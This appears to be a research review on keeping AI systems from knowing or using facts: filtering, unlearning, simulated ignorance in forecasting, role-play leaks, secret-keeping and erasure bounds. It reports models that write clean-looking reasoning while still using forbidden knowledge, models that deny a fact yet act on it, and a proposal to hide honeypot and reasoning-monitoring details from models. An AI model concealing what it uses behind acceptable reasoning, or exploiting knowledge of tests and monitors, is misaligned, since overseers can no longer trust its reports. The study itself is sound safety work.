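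Withholding or unlearning a fact may become more or less effective as models get stronger. Among models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown from filtering increased with size, but GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring facts from scattered clues. The filtering experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones and did not test models that reason at length before answering. Such a model could recover a forgotten fact, such as the Weasley relationship, by combining the facts it still has one step at a time. Developers therefore can't assume that the slowdown will keep increasing in larger models.

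Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could answer only with the summary of a particular research paper. The filtered models did well when they received the summary in the prompt, as they might from a search tool. Circuit breaking prevented this, so a developer can train a model not to use a fact in its prompt. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers trained the model further and then supplied the summary with the questions. They add that a model with a search tool may offer a person little extra help, since the person could use the same tool.

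### Knowledge of human psychology

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. They contrast such knowledge with toxic language, which takes no precise knowledge to produce. They also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to retrain than models trained on unfiltered data.

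Filtering can work for a few facts about people. The result of a particular experiment on persuasion, for example, may appear in a few hundred papers and textbooks, which a filter could remove. But a model could still learn to persuade from advertisements, novels, court transcripts and arguments on web forums, and removing all of these would leave very little text. Filtering individual words would not help much either, because no particular words in a quarrel show how people quarrel.

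Selective gradient masking has a similar difficulty. Developers need text clearly free of the unwanted subject, so that the rest of the network can learn to work without the reserved parameters. Mathematical proofs might qualify, but hardly any ordinary prose would, so the reserved parameters would probably hold much of the model's ability to use language.

General facts about people meet all the conditions that help a model infer a missing fact. They have far more supporting evidence than a fact from the Harry Potter books, which a model can reach by 30 or so routes, and stronger models will probably combine that evidence better. Users also supply new evidence in every conversation. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter to a sister reveals what they fear and which arguments convince them, and a model never trained on a psychology textbook could use both.

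None of these filtering experiments tried to remove human psychology. Rathi and Radford come closest by suggesting a filter for material about AI alignment and evaluation, such as descriptions of honeypots (tests that tempt a model to misbehave) and of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. They expect their results to extend to this material but have not tested whether they do. The material is technical and makes up a small share of the web, so it resembles virology more than psychology. A filter might therefore hide the details of a particular test, much as Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to hide the reviewers' blind spots from the system that designs a transit network. The model could still guess that its makers test it, because people test most of the machines they build.

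## Can a model that has a fact be made not to use it?

Hobson's restriction allows an AI to know the password, as long as the password doesn't affect anything it does. Developers ask for something similar when they tell a language model to disregard part of its input, or to play somebody who has never heard of a product. It is hard to tell from the model's behaviour alone whether it complies, so researchers compare it with a model that lacks the fact, or change the fact and check whether the behaviour changes.

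### Forecasting events that have already happened

To test how well a model forecasts, an evaluator can wait for events to happen, or ask about past events and tell the model to pretend the date is earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether this pretence works. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the answers. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen the answers.

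The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error, (p − y)², where p is the probability given to "yes" and y is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap between the models' scores on the two groups of questions. If it had worked, the scores should have been about equal. It closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars appear so often in training data.

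Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, which suggests that the newer questions were not harder. But this comparison is not quite fair to the models. People made their forecasts soon after each question opened, while a model that obeyed would be looking at most 16 months ahead for the older questions and at least two years ahead for the newer ones.

Better evidence comes from giving the same questions to two models. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended in September of that year. On questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from having seen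 the answers, though this is only one pair of models.

Some models broke the rule openly. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini-2.5-Flash cited ratifications it was not supposed to know about and answered 100 per cent. But another model checked the written reasoning and found no reference to later events in more than 98 per cent of cases. The gap remained even so. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, one Gemini model reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, started from 10 to 20 per cent and settled on 4 per cent. A forecaster who did not know the outcome could have written the same thing, so the models' use of what they knew shows only in the average over many questions.

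The three models trained to reason had slightly cleaner reasoning than the other six but a larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067. Li and colleagues suggest that these models learned to write acceptable reasoning while still giving correct answers because training rewarded both. That would explain the result, but the models differ in other ways too.

Editing the question doesn't remove a fact stored in a model's parameters. *HindsightBench* (2026), a method for detecting hindsight in models, cites earlier work in which models kept their advantage after researchers removed names from the input. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, on about 100 billion tokens of text filtered by date. The 2020 model's prediction errors rise steadily on text written after that year, as expected if its training data contains no later text.

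### Characters who overhear too much

A fact that appears only in the input is easier to study, because researchers can change it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, built 480 short scenes like those a computer game might send to a language model. In one, a character overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model playing the character understands Spanish, but its input lists the languages the character speaks, and Spanish isn't one of them.

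Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang's measure is

net use = (share of replies naming the scene's own object or place) − (share naming the twin's)

A character who guesses blindly is equally likely to name either one, so lucky guesses cancel out. Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 66.7 percentage points when the character didn't know the language being spoken and 72.2 points when the character couldn't hear the speech.

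Most of the models understood the rule. When Zhang asked them out of character whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87 per cent of the scenes. On the scenes where the models answered correctly, net use was still 68.4 points. Thinking before replying made little difference for most models. One model noted that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", and its character then said where the wallet was.

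Zhang tried two main remedies. The first was a prompt that told the model to list only what the character could perceive and understand, then reply from that list. This reduced net use of the hidden fact by 64.7 per cent on average, but the result depended on whether the list left the fact out. Four models left it out and then leaked almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91 per cent of its lists for foreign speech, so its replies still revealed it.

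In the second remedy, a program rather than the model decided what to withhold. It used the scene's records to replace each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." In a set of scenes that also included unseen actions and private messages, this lowered average net use from 60.7 points to zero. Characters still used facts they were allowed to know as readily as before. Deleting the hidden events altogether also stopped the leak, but characters mentioned the observable part in only 32 per cent of replies, compared with 100 per cent when the program left it in.

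The useful finding is that removing the fact did little harm, since a model obviously can't repeat a fact it never received. But the records have to be right about who can perceive what. Zhang's hidden facts were also arbitrary, so nothing else in the scene hinted at them. To hide a password that could be guessed from the dog's name, a program would have to remove the name too.

Some commercial models did well with the instruction alone. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of at most 1 point in the main tests, and still repeated nearly everything the character was allowed to know. For other models, the result depended on details that should not matter. Zhang kept the scenes the same but changed the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the wording of the question. The table gives net use for speech the character couldn't hear,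 in percentage points.

| Model | Original format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.2 | 67.2 |

A developer who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only in the original format would have concluded that it never leaks. Even the perfect scores for GPT-6 Sol show only that the character did not repeat the hidden fact when asked about it.

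### Denying a fact while using it

A character could keep quiet about a hidden fact and still act on it. Zhang tested this on four open-weight models by letting the character choose between two places to search. Characters were 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to choose the first place when the hidden fact pointed there instead of to the second. If the share rose from 25 to 75 per cent, for example, the choice alone would reveal about 0.189 bits about the hidden fact. The fact no longer affected the search when the program had removed it from the input.

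*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* measured use separately from disclosure in the model that denied knowing its user's gender. The model was never told the gender and had to infer it from 500 training examples of advice that suited only one gender. On questions whose right answer depended on gender, it did about as well as a model that had the gender in its prompt. Auditors could often recover such secrets despite the denials.

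Ordinary models can show the same split without being trained to deceive. Some companies use language models to play survey respondents, including people who have never heard of the product in question. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models that the person they were playing had never heard of a certain item, such as psyllium husk, a food supplement. They checked two of the models with 96 questions each, and the simulated person never claimed to know a real item.

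The results were different for the ratings. Lee and colleagues paired each real item with an invented name of similar form, such as "Psyllyer humb", and had the same simulated person rate both from 1 to 7. Real items with a good reputation scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts. The difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across the five models.

For items with a bad reputation, the average difference was only 0.08 points because two opposite effects largely cancelled out, so it isn't evidence that the models ignored what they knew. Real household chemicals with known hazards scored 0.57 points below their twins when the question was about the hazard, while brands with a bad reputation scored 0.63 points above theirs when the question was whether the person would buy from them. The models may have favoured names they recognised unless the question was directly about what was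 wrong with the item.

These differences are small, and knowledge may not explain all of them. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "Psyllyer humb" because it sounds more like a real product. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so they can't say how large the difference would be for someone who had never heard of the product.

### How avoidance gives a secret away

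A model can reveal a secret by avoiding any mention of it. In the two-password example, suppose the user asks whether to plant a maple or a cedar. An assistant that never says the password will always recommend the other tree, which reveals the password. To reveal nothing, it would have to recommend the maple just as often when the password is "maple" as when it is "cedar".

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found that a story can reveal a secret word without containing it. They gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared. A second model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one whose secret was a given word. For five of the seven models, the second model picked correctly between 64 and 79 per cent of the time. A model with the secret "lighthouse", for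 example, wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme, image or word connected with the secret. For nearly all the models, the reader's accuracy fell far below 50 per cent because the stories were conspicuously unlike the secret. A model told to hide "patience" wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at 90 miles an hour. For GPT-5.4, accuracy dropped from 41.9 to 8.8 per cent. Reversing the reader's guesses would make them right 91.2 per cent of the time, so the firmer instruction raised the leak from about 0.02 to 0.57 bits per comparison.

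The firmer instruction made the secret word harder to name, even though it also made the stories depend on the word more. Readers who had 20 attempts to name the word succeeded in 45 of 210 cases under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the firmer one. The exact percentages are uncertain because each model wrote only one story for each of 15 words, and the 420 comparisons reuse those stories. However, the ordinary test gave similar results with two other sets of words.

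Short jokes seemed not to leak the secret word, because the models kept telling the same few. Claude Opus 4.6 told one joke for 11 of the 15 secret words and another for the other four. No reader could guess the word from either joke. But if Opus always told the same joke for the same word, anyone who had learned which words went with which joke would get 0.84 bits of information about the word. With only one joke collected per word, it is impossible to tell whether the choice of joke depended on the word or was chance.

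Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, give evidence that avoidance causes such leaks. They told eight commercial models to protect a random number. For each model, they trained a decoder to guess the number from the model's replies to unrelated requests. Models that avoided the number more strongly also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95, although this mostly reflects the difference between models that leaked a lot and models that hardly leaked. In a more direct test, they put several numbers in the input and told the model to protect one. The decoder recovered the protected number far better than chance, but not the others. For two of the models, a more emphatic instruction made the protected number easier to recover.

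### Training a model to ignore a fact

If instructions are unreliable, developers can try training. Most 2026 work on confidential information involves training models not to disclose it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that training on about 700 examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while models remained useful. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) reports that instructions alone help stronger reasoning models more, while weaker models need training to leak much less personal information in their reasoning.

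Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, trained models to follow instructions about how to reason, using examples that contained no private data. The training also made the models better at obeying instructions to keep secrets out of their reasoning and answers. For the largest Qwen model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, the privacy score on a test involving passwords rose from 41 to 93 per cent, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 45 to 28 per cent. They counted a leak only when the text of a secret appeared in the output. The password test required the model to use the secret, because it had to compare the stored password with the one the user gave before deciding whether to help.

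Consistency training comes closer to non-use. It trains a model to answer the same way whether or not the prompt contains a hint, such as "I believe the answer is B". This resembles what Hobson asks of the laptop assistant. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions of the method on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All the training hints came before the question.

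Every version made the models follow wrong hints less often. On Gemma, two versions removed at least three-quarters of the wrong hints' effect, and the other two removed about half. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a fault, since a good adviser's hint is worth following, but a model forbidden to use the hint would have to ignore it even when it was correct.

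The training did not carry over well to hints in other places. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its effect on either model. One method carried over much better on Llama, so the weakness may not be inevitable. Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads (the parts of a network that pass information between words) that were already known to carry hints to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they would have without the hint corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent. The hint therefore still influenced the answer through these heads after training.

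Deleting the hint from the prompt would have removed its effect completely, wherever it appeared. So far, the 2026 training work doesn't change the lesson of the role-playing scenes that taking a fact out of the input is more reliable than getting a model to ignore it. A password may also be harder to ignore than a hint, because it is useful to the model. The hints gave no real evidence about the answer, so a model lost nothing on average by ignoring them.

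Removing a secret from the input can't help when the fact is stored in the model's parameters, as most facts about human psychology are, or when the model needs the secret for part of its work. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that in these cases the model's outputs would have to be almost equally probable whatever the secret is. When there are few possible secrets, developers could train for this by, for instance, swapping "maple" and "cedar" in otherwise identical prompts and penalising any difference in the replies. Nobody can list all the alternatives to a secret in ordinary prose, and Fairoze and colleagues say it is unclear how to train a model in that case, or whether practice on enough known secrets would carry over to new ones.

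## How much useful knowledge is lost with the secret?

Even a method that hid a secret perfectly would destroy other knowledge, because anything that is evidence about the secret would have to go too. Information theory sets a minimum on this loss. Let X be the data that a system starts with, S the secret, and Z whatever the system keeps or reveals, such as an erased representation or its actions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if Z carries no information about S, then

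I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|S)

The system can therefore keep no more information about the data than would still be uncertain to someone who already knew the secret.

### Deriving the bound

The proof starts by splitting the information that Z carries about X and S together in two different ways:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;S|X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S)

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|S), because I(Z;S|X) = 0 and I(Z;S) = 0

I(Z;X|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S) ≤ H(X|S)

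I(Z;S|X) is zero because the system computes Z from X, possibly using random numbers, with no separate access to the secret. I(Z;S) is zero because Z hides the secret perfectly. The paper also assumes that X, Z and S have finitely many values, that each value of X occurs with only one value of S, and that X has more possible values than S. The proof of the bound doesn't need the last two conditions, but they affect whether a system can reach the bound.

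Suppose X is one of eight equally likely numbers, written as three binary digits, and the secret S is the first digit. X has 3 bits of entropy, and 2 remain once the first digit is known, so H(X|S) is 2 bits. A system can keep exactly 2 bits by publishing the other two digits. If the secret is the whole number, H(X|S) is zero and the system can keep nothing. The same happens in the lock example when burglars only work upwards, because the combination then determines whether a burglar is in the house.

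The smallest possible loss is H(X) − H(X|S), which equals I(X;S), the information that the data X contain about the secret S. This loss is at most H(S), the entropy of the secret.

Sometimes a system has to lose more than this. If nine burglars in ten work upwards, H(X|S) is 0.469 bits, yet an AI that sees only whether somebody is in the house must ignore the burglar completely, because its data have only two possible values, too few to separate harmless information from information that reveals the combination. When the data have more possible values than the secret, there is always some informative output that hides the secret.

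*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows how to reach the bound when the groups defined by the secret have the same set of probabilities. For example, if each group has two equally likely values, the system can output 1 for the first value in either group and 2 for the second. When the probabilities differ, a randomised output can still reach the bound. The paper concludes that the bound cannot be reached in this case, but that is true only if each data value always produces the same output.

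Suppose one group's values have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other's have 0.9 and 0.1. The system lays each group's values end to end along a line of length 1, then cuts both lines at 0.5 and 0.9, which gives pieces of length 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. It outputs one of the pieces covered by the value it saw, chosen at random in proportion to length. Each piece has the same probability in both groups, so the output reveals nothing about the group, but anyone who knows the group can work out the value from the output. If the groups are equally common, the output keeps exactly H(X|S), or 0.734 bits.

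Real methods usually fall short of the bound. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, linear methods such as LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the secret, while earlier nonlinear methods hid the secret but lost much of the other information. The paper's own method reached the bound when the groups had matching probabilities, but it requires those probabilities as input, and they are hard to estimate for real representations with hundreds of dimensions.

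### Allowing some leakage

Without the assumption that I(Z;S) is zero, the same derivation gives

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|S) + I(Z;S)

Each bit of leakage therefore lets the system keep at most one extra bit. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, turned the choice between leakage and usefulness into an optimisation problem. Let ε(u) be the smallest leakage possible for a system that keeps at least u bits about the data. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) proves that

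max(0, u − H(X|S)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u × I(X;S) / H(X)

In the three-digit example, suppose the system must keep 2.5 bits. It could publish the whole number five times in six and nothing otherwise, which leaks 0.83 bits and matches the upper limit. Publishing the two harmless digits every time and the secret digit half the time leaks only 0.5 bits, the lowest amount possible.

The curve ε(u) never becomes less steep, so each additional bit of useful information leaks at least as much about the secret as the one before. If the secret determines the data, the two limits are equal and the system leaks one bit about the secret for every bit it keeps. In less simple cases the best choice is hard to compute, and Makhdoumi and colleagues' algorithm guarantees only a solution that small changes can't improve.

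### When the task depends on the secret

A system can keep as many bits as the bound allows and still lose the information it needs. Suppose the laptop assistant knows the dog's name and the password, each equally likely to be "maple" or "cedar", and the two match for nine users in ten. H(X|S) is then 0.469 bits. The assistant could keep all 0.469 bits by reporting only whether the name and the password match. On its own, that report reveals nothing about the password or the dog's name, so it doesn't help the assistant name the dog in a reminder about the vet.

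If the assistant must name the dog without leaking anything about the password, it can be right at most 60 per cent of the time. It has to say "Maple" equally often whichever password is correct, but the dog is called Maple for 90 per cent of users with one password and 10 per cent of users with the other. However often it says "Maple", its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 80 percentage points, so they average at least 40 per cent.

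*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states this limit for fairness between groups. If the correct answer is "yes" more often in one group than in the other, and the system's representation hides group membership, at least one group's error rate is half the difference in "yes" rates or more. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on the two groups' combined error that holds for any training method.

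Some of the loss in experiments is avoidable, though. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from representations of short biographies and measured how well classifiers could still predict each person's profession. With representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, fully erasing gender reduced accuracy only slightly when the erasure method had the profession labels. Accuracy fell more with BERT's representations. The researchers conclude that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession.

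They also found that erasure lost more useful knowledge when they deliberately made a tweet's mood depend on its dialect. In one version, 80 per cent of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80 per cent of sad tweets were in Standard American English. They attribute this greater loss to the biased sample distorting their measure of dependence. But the limit on error rates implies a loss even with a perfect measure. If the two moods are equally common in such a sample, no predictor that hides the dialect can be right about more than 70 per cent of the tweets.

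### What the answer already gives away

If a task's correct answer is evidence about the secret, hiding the secret completely means distorting the answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two sources of inference. Imputation is what somebody could infer about the secret from the correct answer alone. Conditional leakage is the further information about the secret that the representation gives somebody who already has the answer. There is no conditional leakage when I(S;Z|Y) = 0, where S is the secret, Z is the representation and Y is the answer. This is the condition for a specified onlooker from the discussion of Hobson's proposal, applied to an onlooker who knows Y.

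The main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the secret is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of those without, so the diagnosis alone is strong evidence about the tube.

He and colleagues prove that a representation cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each diagnosis if it keeps any linear signal about the diagnosis. Linear guardedness requires every linear score to have the same average in both groups. Suppose a score averages g₁ for patients with a pneumothorax and g₀ for those without, whether or not they have a tube. Its average is then

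g₀ + 0.88(g₁ − g₀) with a tube, and g₀ + 0.11(g₁ − g₀) without one.

These differ by 0.77(g₁ − g₀). Overall guardedness requires the difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀ and the score can't detect a pneumothorax. The same argument applies to any correlated task and secret. A second version, which covers every kind of predictor, shows that if Z is completely independent of the secret but still informative about a correlated task, anyone who knows the task's answer can learn something about the secret from Z.

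The researchers compared LEACE, which equalises the averages overall, with a variant that equalises them within each diagnosis. They measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows the results for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

| | No erasure | LEACE | Within-diagnosis erasure |
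|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting the tube when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made linear diagnosis much worse, yet it hid the tube from somebody who knew the diagnosis no better than the variant did. Of the damage, 73 per cent came from comparisons between a patient with a pneumothorax and one without, where only one of them had a tube. Treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones because LEACE had moved the average for patients with tubes towards the average for everyone else.

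Two standard checks would have missed the remaining leak. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. An attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. After another method, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes, a neural network given the diagnosis detected tubes better than it had from the original representations.

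The evidence about tubes in patients without a pneumothorax is thin, since each test set contained only 34 such images. The X-rays also provide only one pair of task and secret. To see how the results vary with the strength of the correlation between task and secret, He and colleagues tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task's answer still detected the secret with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. LEACE left between 91.5 and 97.3 per cent of the original conditional leakage, mostly in forms that only nonlinear predictors could detect.

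Erasing within each answer helped mainly when the task and the secret were strongly correlated. In the most correlated third of the pairs, it removed about two-thirds of the damage to the linear predictors' performance on comparisons between groups. In the least correlated third, it did slightly more damage than LEACE. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses. The researchers could predict LEACE's damage on these comparisons quite accurately from the original representations, so a developer could estimate it before erasing anything.

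### Keeping only what the task needs

A more ambitious aim is to remove everything except what the task requires. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, show that this is usually impossible. A representation meets their standard with tolerance γ if, for every attribute S,

P(guessing S from Z and Y) / P(guessing S from Y) ≤ 2^γ

for the best possible guesser. They call what the answer Y reveals by itself the task's fundamental leakage, and the standard permits it. Their theorem states that no representation can meet the standard and also have I(Y;Z) > γ, provided that every answer has at least some probability for every input. It also holds when usefulness is measured by log₂ of the factor by which Z improves the accuracy of predicting Y.

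Suppose a model judges whether people in photographs are smiling, and raises accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent, a factor of 1.8. Its output must then make some attributes at least about 1.8 times as easy to guess, even for somebody who knows the true label. One way to construct such an attribute is to take all the photographs with the same label, divide those the model judges correctly into nine equally common sets, and put its mistakes in a tenth set. Somebody who knows only the label has a 10 per cent chance of guessing which set a photograph is in. Seeing the model's output as well raises the chance to 20 per cent, because it reveals which photographs are mistakes and leaves nine possible sets for the others.

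Nobody would care about most attributes of this kind, so the theorem does not show that a particular secret must leak. But Stadler and colleagues found worrying leaks when they trained models on 12 attributes from a set of 13,143 face photographs. For every task, at least one other attribute leaked by more than the model gained on the task. A model trained to recognise smiles, for example, also revealed whether people were white. When they trained a model against an adversary to hide the attribute that leaked most, another attribute still leaked by more than the model gained on the task.

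The theorem doesn't apply when the input determines the answer with certainty. For example, a system can report whether a number is even without revealing anything else. Many useful tasks lack this certainty because people disagree about the correct label or the evidence is incomplete.

### Keys, weapon designs and human psychology

None of these papers covers every secret an AI might need to keep, so applying their results to such secrets requires some inference. The easiest case is a random 128-bit key unrelated to anything else the system knows. Erasing it removes 128 bits of information and leaves all other knowledge intact. Only tasks that use the key, such as logging in, become harder.

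A weapon design has only one real value, so the bound applies to it only if we assume a prior over other possible designs. The loss of useful knowledge then depends less on the design's length than on how many other questions have answers that vary with it. Suppose there are two equally likely designs, based on different chemical reactions. If the answer to a question about fertiliser is "yes" with 60 per cent probability under one design and 40 per cent under the other, a system that hides the design can be right at most 90 per cent of the time. Questions about history would probably be unaffected. This pattern fits the filtering experiments, in which models lost knowledge of dangerous biology but did about as well as before on general knowledge.

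Human psychology affects many more questions, including which explanation a pupil will understand, whether patients will take their medicine and how a jury will react to a witness. If two possible psychologies are equally likely, and the answer to one of these questions is always "yes" under the first and always "no" under the second, a system that hides the difference between them can only guess.

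A rule that lets a system use whatever its task reveals would help a system that designs computer chips, because a good chip reveals little about how people think. It would help an assistant that writes condolence letters much less, because a good letter reveals a lot about how people grieve. Developers can therefore keep a system ignorant of human psychology without losing much useful knowledge only if its work hardly involves people, as in the proposal for STEM AI.

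### Where judgement begins

The bounds give every bit equal weight. A 128-bit key uses more of the allowance than the one bit recording whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, but losing that bit could kill someone. Developers have to decide which tasks matter before they can tell whether a loss is acceptable.

They also have to choose the prior. All these quantities depend on how the data and the secret vary together. Hospital records can show this for chest tubes and diagnoses, but no records exist of worlds with other weapon designs or other human minds. In Hobson's flatland example, a strange prior made ordinary bridge-building count as a leak, and a strange prior over possible psychologies could make almost any skill look like a leak.

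Developers must also decide which inferences to permit. In the X-ray study by He and colleagues, an attacker without the diagnosis detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.857 after within-diagnosis erasure, compared with 0.804 after LEACE. They accept this because the diagnosis would reveal as much anyway. A patient who agreed to share a diagnosis but not a treatment history might disagree. Stadler and colleagues warn that a task's fundamental leakage can cause harm, for example when a rating of attractiveness reveals someone's gender.

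The bounds that use mutual information assume an attacker with unlimited computing power. Developers who want protection only against attackers with realistic computing power may be able to keep more information than H(X|S), for example by encrypting the data. But if the system also holds the key, it can decrypt the data and use the secret.
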